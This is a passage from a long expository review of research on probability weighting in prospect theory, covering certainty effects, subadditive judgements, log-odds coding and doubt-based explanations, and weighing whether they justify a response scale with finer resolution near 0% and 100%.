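The definition published in 1995 mistakenly required only that both conditions hold for some pair of constants. Wakker (1998), in *A Correction of Tversky, Amos & Peter P. Wakker (1995)*, pointed out that every weighting function meets this requirement, because with both constants set to 1 the conditions apply only to intervals of zero width. The corrected definition fixes the constants first, and a curve is subadditive with respect to those constants. Wakker recommends 0.10 for both. The first five percentage points must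 then count for at least as much as any five-point interval ending at or below 90%, and the last five for at least as much as any starting at or above 10%.

Researchers can test the property without measuring how much people value money. Suppose someone is indifferent between an 11% chance of 1 million dollars and an 8% chance of 5 million. This indifference already accounts for how much more the person values 5 million than 1 million. Researchers then add an 89% chance of 1 million to each option, so the first becomes a sure million and the second leaves a 3% chance of getting nothing. Under expected utility theory, the person should still be indifferent. If the person now prefers the sure million, the extra 89 points have more weight when they make a million certain than when they raise the chance of at least a million from 8% to 97%.

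Tversky and Wakker describe violations of bounded subadditivity as rare. In one experiment they cite, the estimates for only 5 of 114 people were inconsistent with it. But the property is weaker than it may look, because it only compares intervals that touch an endpoint with intervals that don't. A weighting function that jumps at 0 and 1 and is straight in between would satisfy both inequalities, even though the step from 97% to 98% would count as much as the step from 50% to 51%.

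### Very small and very large probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman say their formula fits reasonably well between 5% and 95%, and it does worse outside that range. With their parameter values, a 99% chance of $200 should be worth about $180, and a 99% chance of $400 about $360. The students' median valuations were $188 and $377. The last percentage point is therefore worth about $20 and $40 under the formula, but the students valued it at $12 and $23.

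At probabilities even closer to 0 and 1, the formulas have little basis in data. The 1992 formula gives a one-in-a-million chance about 220 times the weight it has in expected utility theory, and Prelec's gives it about 4,000 times. The formulas make both curves infinitely steep at 0 and at 1, but no experiment has measured this.

When Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979, they were unsure how people treat extreme probabilities, and they drew the weighting function with a gap at each end. *Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) quotes their explanation. There may be a minimum weight that people can give an event unless they ignore it altogether, which they may do to simplify the problem. At the other end, "the difference between high probability and certainty is either neglected or exaggerated". Their 1992 paper repeats the warning for very small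 probabilities, which people may greatly overweight or ignore.

Experiments on insurance provide some evidence that people ignore very small probabilities. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues offered people insurance against losses of different sizes, making the larger losses rarer so that the average loss stayed the same. Below a certain probability, far fewer people bought insurance, even when the premium was subsidised. This conflicts with the standard weighting functions, which overweight small probabilities more and more as these approach 0, which should make people keener to insure.

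al-Nowaihi and Dhami also cite drivers who run red lights or use a phone at the wheel. These examples are less convincing, because drivers who overrate their own skill may believe that a crash is less likely than it is. Giving no weight to a known risk and underestimating the risk can lead to the same behaviour, and accident statistics can't tell them apart.

People may differ in which mistake they make. al-Nowaihi and Dhami mention evidence that some people focus mainly on the probability of a loss and ignore it if the probability is below some threshold, while others focus mainly on the loss's size. An average curve would then describe neither group. Also, someone who ignores a risk when making a decision might still be able to report it.

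People who overweight tiny probabilities may still barely distinguish one from another. On Prelec's curve, doubling a chance from one in a million to two in a million raises its weight by only 20%. The curve is extremely steep there, so an extra millionth of probability adds far more weight than it does in the middle, but the two weights are still similar. Prelec counts this as a strength of the formula, since the difference between one and two chances in a million seems negligible. However, it makes the steepness harder to use as a reason for a finer scale.

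### Is the curve steep near certainty, or does it jump?

Suppose that w(p) = 0.9p for every probability below 1, and that w(1) = 1. This curve is straight until it jumps at certainty. It rises by 0.145 from 95% to 100%, almost exactly as much as under the log-odds formula in the table, so an experiment that compared only those two probabilities couldn't distinguish the two curves. But from 97% to 98%, the curve with the jump rises by 0.009, the same as for every other one-point step up to 99%. The log-odds curve rises by 0.024 there, more than three times as much as it does from 50% to 51%.

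Prelec's paper includes a version of the formula that allows such a jump by multiplying the weight of every probability below 1 by a constant no greater than 1. It is hard to tell from certainty equivalents whether the jump is needed to describe people's choices, because every question compares a gamble with a sure amount. If sure money has a special appeal, it affects every answer.

In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) avoided sure amounts in most of their questions. They gave 76 students in San Diego a gamble with two prizes, such as a 50% chance of 10 dollars and a 50% chance of 30. The students then said what chance of winning 30 dollars, and otherwise nothing, would be equally good. Andreoni and Sprenger call this chance, q, the uncertainty equivalent. They repeated the question with the chance of the smaller prize, p, set at values from 5% to 100%, and paid each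 student for one randomly chosen decision.

Under expected utility theory, the indifference means that:

p × u(10) + (1 − p) × u(30) = q × u(30) + (1 − q) × u(0)

Setting u(0) = 0 and solving for q gives:

q = 1 − p × [1 − u(10)/u(30)]

So q should fall in a straight line as p rises. Prospect theory instead predicts a sharp drop at the end, because it gives a lot of weight to a 5% chance. When p rises from 95% to 100%, the chance of getting 30 dollars instead of 10 falls from 5% to zero. With the 1992 parameter values, q should then fall by about 16 points, from 58% to 42%.

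The students' average q fell in nearly a straight line while p was at or below 75%. But it hardly changed as p rose from 95% to 100%, going from 53.8% to 54.1%. On average, then, they valued a sure 10 dollars about as much as a gamble that paid 10 dollars 95% of the time and 30 dollars the rest of the time. In at least one of three sets of prizes, 38% of the students valued the sure amount more than the gamble, although the gamble could never pay less. The other 62% stayed close to the straight line throughout.

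A wish to avoid winning nothing can't explain this result, because the gamble, like the sure 10 dollars, always pays something. Andreoni and Sprenger favour a model in which probabilities are unweighted and the utility of a sum of money jumps when it is certain. They also collected ordinary certainty equivalents from the same students, which produced the familiar weighting curve with an exponent of 0.73. The students who overvalued sure amounts most tended to have the most curved weighting functions. This link was clearest at high probabilities and not significant at low ones, so a preference for certainty explains the curve better at high probabilities.

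The 38% may be an overestimate. Students answered by picking the row of a list where they would switch options, and most rows were 5 percentage points apart. Under expected utility theory, q should fall by only about 1 to 2 points between p = 95% and p = 100%, so a one-row slip could look like a preference for certainty. Andreoni and Sprenger point out that such reversals occurred in 17.5% of comparisons between 95% and 100%, and in only 4.3% of comparisons that didn't involve certainty. But many of the other comparisons were between probabilities that were far apart, where a one-row slip would rarely reverse the order. Comparing 90% with 95% would be a fairer test. Still, slips alone don't explain why the average stopped falling, or why the 16-point drop never appeared.

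Some choices without a sure option suggest that the curve bends gradually, at least near 0. In an earlier study by Prelec, most people preferred a 2% chance of 20,000 dollars to a 1% chance of 30,000. But most also preferred a gamble with a 32% chance of 20,000 and a 1% chance of 30,000 to a 34% chance of 20,000. In prospect theory, these choices imply that the step from 1% to 2% adds more weight than the step from 33% to 34%. Neither step starts at 0, so a jump in the curve at 0 can't explain the difference.

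Evidence for the top of the scale is more mixed. Wu and Gonzalez used series of similar choices to locate the flattest part of the curve, and concluded that the curve gets steadily steeper above a probability of about 40%. The 1992 medians also rise quickly between 90% and 99%, before certainty. But those medians come from comparisons with sure amounts, and the rise could be the jump at certainty appearing slightly early because students treated 99% as certain.

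If the extra sensitivity comes from a jump at 100%, it doesn't justify more space around 97% or 98%, because the step from 97% to 98% would affect people's choices no more than a step of the same size in the middle of the scale.

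## Whether judgements of probability show the same pattern

The steep ends of the weighting curve are inferred from people's choices, and Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 against reading decision weights as degrees of belief. They gave the example of a bet on a fair coin. Any reasonable person will say that heads has a 50% chance and will be equally willing to bet on heads or tails. But people's choices usually imply a decision weight below 0.5 for each side (about 0.42 on the 1992 curve).

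The two weights then add up to only 0.84, although one side has to come up. Kahneman and Tversky call this shortfall subcertainty, and they derive it from the Allais choices in Problems 1 and 2. With decision weights in place of probabilities, taking the sure 2,400 in Problem 1 means that:

v(2,400) > w(0.66) × v(2,400) + w(0.33) × v(2,500)

Choosing the 33% chance of 2,500 in Problem 2 means that:

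w(0.33) × v(2,500) > w(0.34) × v(2,400)

The first line stays true if w(0.34) × v(2,400), which is smaller, replaces its last term. Dividing by v(2,400) then gives:

1 > w(0.66) + w(0.34)

If these weights were beliefs, the people who made both choices would think that the chances of a 66% event happening and not happening add up to less than 100%. It is much more likely that they accepted the percentages on the questionnaire and still disliked the gamble.

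### Overweighting and overestimating

Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year. One owner believes the chance is 5% and buys insurance at a high price. Another knows it is 1% and pays the same price anyway. The first owner overestimates the risk and the second overweights it. Flood records could change the first owner's mind, but the second would learn nothing new from them. If asked to mark the chance of a flood on a slider, the first would choose 5% and the second 1%.

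Wakker (2004), in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, gives a more extreme case. If a probability of 0.001 has a decision weight of 0.01, the probability may count for ten times as much in the person's decision without the person thinking the event is ten times as likely as it is.

In the experiments on gambles, researchers stated every probability and assumed that participants believed it, which ruled out overestimation. The assumption is reasonable for a coin or an urn, but a suspicious participant who is told "99%" might believe the chance is lower. Some of what looks like overweighting would then be disbelief. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the probability, and Kahneman and Tversky expected overestimation and overweighting to both increase the influence of rare events there.

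### Judging first, weighting second

In the 1990s, several researchers, including Tversky, Fox, Wu and Gonzalez, combined the two errors in a two-stage model. A person first judges how likely an event A is, which gives a judged probability P(A). The weighting function then turns that judgement into a decision weight:

W(A) = w(P(A))

A ticket that pays x dollars if A happens is worth W(A) × v(x). When someone states the probability in advance, the first stage is unnecessary, and the model reduces to ordinary prospect theory.

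In a race between ten evenly matched horses, each has a 10% chance of winning. Suppose a spectator puts the chance of any one horse winning at 17%, and the chance that one of two named horses will win at 25%. If the spectator values money in proportion to its amount and weights probabilities according to the 1992 curve, the decision weights are w(0.17) = 0.24 for one horse and w(0.25) = 0.29 for two. A ticket that pays 100 dollars if one named horse wins is then worth 24 dollars to the spectator, and adding a second horse to the ticket is worth only 5 dollars more.

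The same calculation with one or both distortions removed gives these values:

| Distortion | Ticket on one horse | Extra value of a second horse |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $10 |
| Judgement only | $17 | $8 |
| Weighting only | $19 | $7 |
| Both | $24 | $5 |

The two middle rows are nearly the same. A researcher who knew only what the spectator would pay for tickets could not tell whether the spectator misjudged the horses or overweighted a correct judgement. To find out which, the researcher must also ask for the spectator's probabilities or offer bets with known chances. A slider would record only the first stage, with answers of 17% and 25%.

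### Bets on events with unknown probabilities

Tversky and Fox (1995), in *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of bet in several studies. They found bounded subadditivity in both, but people were less sensitive to differences in likelihood when they didn't know the probabilities. The two-stage model explains this if the curve for judged probability has the same shape as the weighting function, because the two distortions then compound, as they do in the last row of the table.

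A study of professional options traders more clearly separates how people judge probabilities from how they respond to known ones. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked traders to price gambles with known chances and bets on the future values of various stocks. The traders' prices for the gambles with known chances matched the expected value, with no sign of a certainty effect. But their prices for the stock bets were extra sensitive to impossibility and certainty.

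If the traders weighted known probabilities linearly, the weighting stage can't have caused the pattern in the stock bets. Fox and his co-authors attribute it to the traders' judgements of probability. In the horse race example, the traders belong in the "judgement only" row. Their results show that the pattern can appear in judgement without appearing in choices between ordinary gambles, so it is hard to treat the two as a single effect. However, options traders are a poor guide to how most people treat stated probabilities, because they work with expected values every day.

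### Why judgements are subadditive

A person's judgement is subadditive when A and B can't both happen and the person gives "A or B" a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give A and B separately. The spectator's figures are subadditive because the separate answers, 17% and 17%, add up to 34%, while the answer for the pair was 25%.

In 1994, Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed an explanation called support theory. In an experiment, people estimated on average a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

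According to support theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

A broad description usually has less support than its parts have when someone lists them, and never more. "Natural causes" may not bring every disease to mind, and the diseases people do think of are less vivid than they would be on a list.

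For the horse race, suppose each named horse has a support of 1. The other nine would have a support of 9 if the spectator considered them one by one, but "some other horse" might have a support of only 5. The named horse then gets 1/(1 + 5), or 17%, and the rest get 83%. These two answers add to 100%, as they always do under the formula when there are only two alternatives. But if the spectator judged each of the ten horses this way, the ten answers would total 167%.

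This explains why people can overestimate the probability of unlikely events even when they aren't attracted to slight possibilities. The spectator, who has no money on the race, overestimates one horse's chances by thinking about that horse in detail and the other nine as a group.

### Additive in the middle

Wu and Gonzalez (1999), in *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty*, used the two-stage model to find where on the scale each distortion occurs. Their results support a property they call interior additivity, in which judgements are subadditive at the boundaries but additive away from them.

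The spectator's answers would have this property if they went up as follows:

| Horses named | True chance | Judged chance | Points added by the last horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% | 17 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 8 |
| 3 | 30% | 33% | 8 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 8 |
| 8 | 80% | 75% | 8 |
| 9 | 90% | 83% | 8 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 17 |

The first and tenth horses each add 17 points, the first because it makes a win possible and the tenth because it makes a win certain. Each of the others adds about 8 points.

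The weighting function differs in that its slope also changes through the middle of the scale. On Wu and Gonzalez's evidence, then, the gradual increase in sensitivity towards the ends arises at the weighting stage, and judgement adds something closer to a step at each end.

Interior additivity doesn't establish how sharp that step is. The extra 7 or so points could come all at once, when an event stops being impossible, or over the first few percentage points of true probability. A ten-horse race can't show which, because it has no event with a chance between 0 and 10%, the range that matters most to a scale designer.

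### Superadditive judgements

People sometimes make the opposite error and give the whole a higher probability than the sum of its parts. Support theory rules this out when a description only spells out what a broader one already covers, and it requires the judged probabilities of two exhaustive alternatives to add up to exactly 100%, but both predictions have exceptions.

Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found in 1999 that the probabilities people give to two alternatives can total less than 100%. Their questions concerned obscure facts, such as whether gasoline or alcohol has the higher freezing point. When people know of almost no evidence for either answer, they may give a low probability to whichever one the question names.

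Listing examples can also lower an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The unusual examples seem to draw attention away from common causes of death such as heart disease and cancer.

These results make it risky to treat subadditivity as a fixed feature of belief. The wording of the question and the person's knowledge partly determine whether a judgement near 0 is too high or too low. Windschitl's concern about numeric estimates also applies here, since people who remember that the chances of an event happening and not happening must total 100% can correct their answers to fit, whatever they feel.

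### Inferring beliefs from matched bets

The two-stage model relies on people's statements of probability, which many economists distrust. Wakker shows how to separate belief from attitude to risk using choices alone. The researcher offers a ticket that pays x dollars if event A happens, and then looks for a known probability p at which a chance of the same prize is equally attractive. At that point:

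W(A) × v(x) = w(p) × v(x)

The value of the prize cancels, which leaves W(A) = w(p). Wakker defines the belief component F(A) as this matching probability p, so W(A) = w(F(A)). The researcher doesn't need to know the shape of w, because w applies equally to both tickets.

Tversky and Wakker put the cash value of a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, and that of a 95% chance at 78 dollars. Suppose someone with these valuations would pay 14 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it snows tomorrow. The price suggests a 14% chance of snow if it is read directly as a belief, but the matching probability is 5%. Likewise, a price of 78 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the weather is dry implies a matching probability of 95%. All the distortion in these prices comes from the person's attitude to risk, and using matching probabilities removes it.

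This calculation works for any choices that fit the formulas for the two tickets, so it cannot by itself prove anything about belief. Wakker proves that F is subadditive exactly when the person is less sensitive to uncertainty than to known risk, which can be tested. Suppose a ticket on A matches a 20% chance, and a ticket on "A or B" matches a 30% chance. Adding B to A is then worth as much as adding 10 percentage points. If the person is less sensitive to uncertainty, a ticket on B alone should match a chance of at least 10%, perhaps 15%. A mirror-image condition applies near certainty, where removing B from a sure win should lower its value at least as much as removing 10 percentage points.

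Abdellaoui, Vossmann and Weber measured F this way in 2003 and, as Wakker reports, found it subadditive. So the pattern doesn't depend on asking people for numbers, and it remains after the method removes the weighting of known probabilities.

But matched bets can reflect things other than belief. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known cases in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. For them, a bet on either colour from the second urn therefore matches a chance below 50%. The two matching probabilities total less than 100%, although few people would say that a ball might be neither colour.

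Ellsberg's other urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or amber in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black or on amber. A bet on either black or amber alone therefore matches a known chance below one third. Together the two colours have a known chance of two thirds, so F is superadditive. Wakker treats this as an exception that arises because each colour is unattractive on its own, while the pair has a known probability. He quotes Tversky's view that uncertainty is a richer domain than risk and that most laws about it have exceptions. That description is fair, but the theorem's condition still fails in one of the most famous examples in the field.

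People sometimes prefer an uncertain bet to one with known chances when they feel competent to judge it. A basketball fan might think a team has a 60% chance of winning, yet value a bet on it as much as a lottery with a 65% chance of the same prize. Wakker accepts that F may need to be split again, into belief and a liking or dislike for the source of the uncertainty. Separating the two requires another measure of belief, and the obvious one is to ask people how likely they think the event is.

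### Which part of the effect reaches stated beliefs

The second premise of the argument for a finer scale was that equal steps in probability count for more near 0 and 1 in people's beliefs, as well as in their choices. This is partly true. When people judge the probability of events for themselves, the difference between impossible and possible, or between possible and certain, often takes up a disproportionate part of the scale. Stated probabilities and matched bets both show this pattern, and the options traders show it without the usual certainty effect. When people already know the probability, as with a fair coin, there is no reason to think that their beliefs depart from it. Allais's problem stated every probability, so the special appeal of its sure prize is evidence only about choice. Most of the gradual increase in sensitivity towards 0 and 1 also seems to arise in choice rather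 than in belief.

The part of the pattern that does appear in beliefs only weakly supports a finer scale. An evenly spaced slider can already record it, since the spectator who thinks a 10% horse has a 17% chance can answer 17%. More room between 0 and 5% would not correct that answer, because the error comes from how the spectator thought about the other nine horses. In the extreme case Wakker describes, a person has only three degrees of belief (certainly true, certainly false and possible). Such a person is as sensitive to the endpoints as anyone could be, but would have no use for a scale that separated 1% from 2%.

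## Why the ends of the scale might be special

A steep weighting curve shows that people react strongly to changes near 0 and 1, but not that they can tell neighbouring values apart there. To find out whether they can, a researcher needs to know both the average and the spread of each person's answers.

Suppose someone's estimates average 5% when the true risk is 1%, and 8% when it is 2%. If repeated estimates of the same risk usually fall within 3 points of their average, the two risks are fairly easy to tell apart. If they are often 30 points off, the variation hides the 3-point gap. Discrimination therefore depends on the steepness of the curve divided by the spread of the answers, and a weighting function gives only the steepness.

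### Two reference points

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman explained the shape of their curve by diminishing sensitivity, the principle that a change matters less the further it is from a reference point. Probability has two natural reference points, impossibility and certainty, so people are most sensitive to changes near 0% and 100% and least sensitive somewhere in between.

People judge other quantities in a similar way. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, a paper on the link between number sense and probability judgement, gives the example that the difference between 10 and 20 feels larger than the difference between 1,010 and 1,020. Unlike whole numbers, probabilities have a second natural boundary, at 1. According to the same paper, people find 0.99 and 1 easier to tell apart than 0.50 and 0.51, and the difference also feels larger to them.

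The claim that differences in probability seem larger near 0 and 1 is separate from the claim that they are easier to discriminate there. The paper's most prominent example, the weighting function from prospect theory, supports only the first claim. The students who told Gonzalez and Wu which improvements seemed more significant were also judging the size of a difference, since they could all tell the stated probabilities apart.

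Diminishing sensitivity fits the bottom of the scale well, where the step from 1% to 2% counts for more than the step from 33% to 34%, but it fits the top less well. If Andreoni and Sprenger are right that preferences jump when an outcome becomes certain, sensitivity doesn't decline gradually from 100%, and certainty needs a separate explanation. The principle also describes the curve more than it explains it, since it leaves open why the mind should use 0% and 100% as reference points and how quickly sensitivity declines with distance from them.

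### Coding in log odds

A second explanation is that the mind represents probabilities in log odds. In 2012, Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney collected 20 datasets from 12 studies and found that a straight line in log odds fitted all of them well. Some of the data were decision weights from gambles. Others were people's estimates of how often each letter appears in written English, or their confidence that they had detected a faint signal. If p is the true probability and π is the estimate or decision weight, the line is:

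ln[π/(1 − π)] = γ × ln[p/(1 − p)] + (1 − γ) × ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ is the probability that the person gets right, and γ is the slope. Gonzalez and Wu used this formula for decision weights, but here it is written to show the crossing point. With Tversky and Fox's estimates, p₀ is about 30%.

If the slope γ is 0.5 and p₀ is 50%, the person takes the square root of the odds. A 98% chance has odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or 87.5%. A 99% chance becomes 90.9%. Going from 98% to 99% therefore raises the person's answer by 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 points for going from 50% to 51%.

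The steep ends in this example come from the shrinking. With γ = 1, a person could code every probability in log odds and still report it correctly. With γ above 1, the curve is flattest at the ends. Zhang and Maloney found both kinds of curve in the same people under different conditions, even when the two kinds of trial came in random order. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, most of the 22 participants overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones, but a few did the reverse.

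Log-odds coding could still make people better at telling values apart near the ends, whatever the slope. Suppose the mental code has random noise with a constant standard deviation of 0.2 in log odds. In probability, that standard deviation is about 0.2 × p(1 − p), which is 5 percentage points at 50% but only 0.2 points at 1%. Someone with this code could make good use of a scale with much more room at the ends.

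Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2019), in *The Bounded Rationality of Probability Distortion*, acknowledge that the straight line had no theory behind it and propose a bounded log-odds model instead. In this model, the mind fits a limited range of log odds onto an internal scale of fixed length and constant noise. It treats anything beyond that range as equal to the nearest limit. If someone's range runs from 5% to 95%, for example, then 1% and 3% both look like 5%. The model also assumes that people pull their less reliable estimates further towards an anchor.

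Zhang and colleagues compared 12 models using data from 75 people, who valued gambles and estimated the proportion of black or white dots in a display, and Gonzalez and Wu's valuations from another 10 people. The models combined three mental scales, bounded or unbounded, with two ways of correcting for unreliable estimates. The bounded log-odds model fitted best in both tasks. It was hardly better than the straight line for the average participant, but it described individuals better, and this was most of its advantage.

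The fitted length of a person's internal scale was fairly stable across two days, with correlations of 0.57 for gambles and 0.80 for dots. The correlation between the two tasks was only 0.21. This is some evidence for a shared limit, but a person's performance with dots only weakly predicts how they treat gambles.

Maloney, quoted by Medical Xpress (2020), compares the brain to a microscope with variable magnification. It can cover a wide range of probabilities coarsely or a narrow range precisely, so someone thinking about causes of death can zoom in on very small probabilities. In log odds, the range from 0.1% to 5% is about two thirds as long as the range from 5% to 95%. Fitting the shorter range to the same internal scale would therefore cut the noise by about a third.

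The limits of the range matter for the design of response scales. Zhang and colleagues found that participants' ranges were far narrower than the range of probabilities in the experiment. If people don't adjust their range to the question, they treat the most extreme probabilities as much the same, although a log-odds slider spreads these furthest apart. If they can adjust it, a scale covering only small probabilities might prompt them to do so.

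### Measuring precision instead of assuming it

The bounded model assumes that the mental scale is in log odds or something similar. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, instead used people's answers to estimate how precisely the mind codes each probability. In their model, a person receives a noisy mental signal of the true probability, combines it with expectations about which probabilities are common, and gives the average of the values that remain plausible.

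Sharper coding near the ends then produces the familiar distortion. Suppose the signal points to 10%, give or take one unit of log odds. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%, a range whose midpoint is about 14%. The uncertainty extends further towards the middle of the scale than towards the end, so a sensible guess is higher than 10%. With moderate noise and no expectations either way, the average error is approximately:

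2σ² × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

With σ = 0.5, the average answer is 13.6% when the true probability is 10%, and 86.4% when it is 90%. The error is zero at 50% and shrinks back to zero towards 0% and 100%. Here people overestimate low probabilities because they see them relatively clearly, which is the opposite of what one might expect.

When 86 people estimated proportions of dots, the fitted precision was highest near 0 and 1. A model with equal precision everywhere couldn't reproduce the pattern of errors. Choices between gambles gave a similar result. Across 187,150 choices by 153 people, the model with freely fitted precision outperformed the equal-precision model, Prelec's formula and a straight line in log odds. But when 75 people stated cash values for gambles, the equal-precision model fitted almost as well as the freely fitted one. All versions of the model predicted new data better than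 the bounded log-odds model in the dot and cash-value tasks, the only two where Tong and colleagues could compare them directly.

Tong and colleagues also suggest why the mind might use log odds for dots. People judge numbers roughly by their ratios, as if on a logarithmic scale. If the mind codes the numbers of black and white dots this way, the difference between the two codes is the logarithm of the ratio of black to white dots, which is the log odds of black. Adding a small constant to each count keeps the precision from becoming infinite when one colour is absent.

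Another possible explanation is efficient coding, in which the mind is most precise about the probabilities it meets most often. If these were mostly very low or very high, precision would be highest at the ends of the scale. However, models that tied precision to people's expectations in this way fitted the dot data much worse than models that let the two differ.

These results are the best evidence that people perceive differences more sharply near 0 and 1. They are limited as evidence about belief, because a display of dots contains the proportion that people have to report, while someone asked about the chance of a war has nothing comparable to count. The sharpness is also partly a feature of the model, because it is inferred from the size and variability of errors rather than tested directly by asking people which of two displays has more black dots.

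### Remembered cases

People may judge some probabilities by recalling similar cases. A nurse might estimate the risk of a complication by thinking of several past patients and counting how many had it. Such estimates vary less when the true probability is near 0 or 1, even if people have no special mental scale for probability.

Count each patient with the complication as 1 and each without it as 0. If the true risk is p, the average of these values is p, and their variance is:

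p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × (0 − p)² = p(1 − p)

If the cases are independent, the variance of their total is n × p(1 − p). The estimate is the total divided by n, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n and its standard deviation is:

√[p(1 − p)/n]

The next table shows the noise for a nurse who recalls 100 patients and for a person whose mental code has a constant noise of 0.2 in log odds. The two noise levels are equal at 50%.

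| True probability | Noise with 100 recalled cases | Noise with log-odds coding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 10% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 5% | 2.2 points | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.1% | 0.3 points | 0.02 points |

The noise shrinks towards 0 in both cases, but much more slowly for the nurse. At a true risk of 0.1%, the nurse's noise is three times as large as the risk, and nine times out of ten the nurse recalls no cases. Measured in log odds, the nurse's estimates become less precise towards the ends. A log-odds slider would spread them out and could make a difference between two random samples look like a difference in belief. The arcsine scale suits this kind of noise and stretches the ends much less.

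Sampling cannot be the full explanation, at least for dots. It implies that answers vary most around 50%, but Tong and colleagues found that the variation dips there. They attribute the dip to a strong expectation that proportions will be close to a half. Recalled cases are also unlikely to be an independent sample, since a nurse may remember the one patient who nearly died better than the 99 who recovered.

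### Doubt and the pull towards the middle

Answers may also shrink towards a middle value because people are unsure of them. To study this, Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people how much they doubted their answers. In one experiment, 500 people stated the sure amount they valued as much as a gamble, then gave the chance that their true valuation was within 50 cents of that amount. In another, 500 people saw balls drawn from one of two bags and judged how likely it was to be each bag, then gave the chance that the best possible answer was within one percentage point of theirs. Enke and Graeber call the remaining probability, that the value lies outside the range, cognitive uncertainty.

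People reported some doubt about 83% of the valuations and 93% of the judgements. The more doubt they had, the less their answers depended on the true probability. A 10-point increase in the chance of winning raised the valuation of a gamble by 7.3% of the prize when people reported no doubt, and by about 4% at 50% doubt. For the bags, a 10-point increase in the correct probability raised the answer by 7.1 points with no doubt and by about 5 points at 50% doubt.

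Enke and Graeber describe the average answer as a mixture:

answer = λ × correct answer + (1 − λ) × default

The default is what the person would answer without thinking, and λ is smaller when the person is less sure. The estimated default was 52% for the bags and 43% of the prize for the gambles.

To test whether difficulty causes answers to shrink towards the middle, one experiment made some problems harder by replacing numbers with sums. For example, a 10% chance became "(7×6/2 − 11)%". Doubt rose by 45% for gambles and 48% for bags, and answers moved further towards the middle. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weighting curve reflects a fixed taste for certainty, since the chance of winning was the same in both versions.

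If people mix the true probability with a default answer using a fixed weight, their answers form a straight line, which is no steeper between 1% and 5% than between 40% and 45%. The ends are steeper because people were more confident when the right answer was close to 0 or 1, so they gave the true probability more weight. Suppose the default is 50% and the weight on the true probability, λ, is 0.9 at 1%, 0.8 at 5%, and 0.6 from 40% to 45%. The answers at 1%, 5%, 40% and 45% are then 5.9%, 14%, 44% and 47%. For each percentage point of true probability, the answer rises by about 2 points between 1% and 5%, and by 0.6 points between 40% and 45%.

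People could be more confident near the ends because they discriminate between probabilities better there, which would bring this explanation closer to log-odds coding. But they could also be more confident because the arithmetic is easier. Seeing that a 99% chance of 20 dollars is worth almost 20 dollars doesn't require a fine sense of probability. Enke and Graeber's measure cannot separate these two causes, and they caution that it combines many sources of doubt.

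Doubt doesn't explain everything, since even among people who reported none, valuations moved less than one-for-one with probability on average, though the median valuations were close to correct. Enke and Graeber also have no theory of where the default comes from. They tried to shift it by dividing the same problem into ten possible outcomes instead of two, with mixed results. They acknowledge that people often underweight rare events when they learn about them from experience, and that their measure may not account for this.

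### Boundaries

Answers near a boundary can be biased inwards even when people are equally precise across the whole scale. Nobody can report a probability below 0, so errors near 0 are mostly upwards. Bedi, de Hollander and Ruff (2025), in *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions in Noisy Inference*, tested whether other boundaries have the same effect. They told people that the probabilities in a set of questions would fall within a certain range, which created a new boundary at 50% in one experiment and at 34% and 66% in two others. Two of the experiments, with 71 and 69 people, used gambles, and the third, with 59, used perceptual estimates.

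Answers fell just below each new boundary and rose just above it, so each part of the scale had its own small weighting curve. The boundary at 50% shifted valuations of gambles by about 15%. Answers also varied less near the boundaries. Fixed coding in log odds can't explain these results, because log odds have no special point at 34%.

The smaller variation near a boundary doesn't necessarily mean better discrimination. If the boundary only cuts off part of the noise, it moves the average answers closer together as well as reducing their spread, so neighbouring values are no easier to tell apart. Tong and colleagues object that a boundary alone would produce the largest distortion exactly at 0 and 1, where the usual weighting curve has none. Their dot data support this objection, but their cash valuations are compatible with a pure boundary effect.

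### Complexity without risk

If the weighting curve comes from difficulty, it should also appear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with riskless "mirrors" of gambles. The mirror of a 10% chance of 25 dollars is a sure payment of 10% of 25 dollars, or 2.50 dollars. In five experiments, people valued mirrors and gambles almost identically, and those who showed the strongest distortions for mirrors tended to show them for gambles too. Attitudes to chance cannot explain why people would overvalue a mirror, because its payment is certain.

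Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, attribute the result to confusion about the task. Three quarters of Oprea's participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. These participants chose a plainly worse option 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Among the other quarter, the median valuations of mirrors did not show the pattern. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, adds that Oprea's paper doesn't discuss how complexity would produce the particular distortions in prospect theory.

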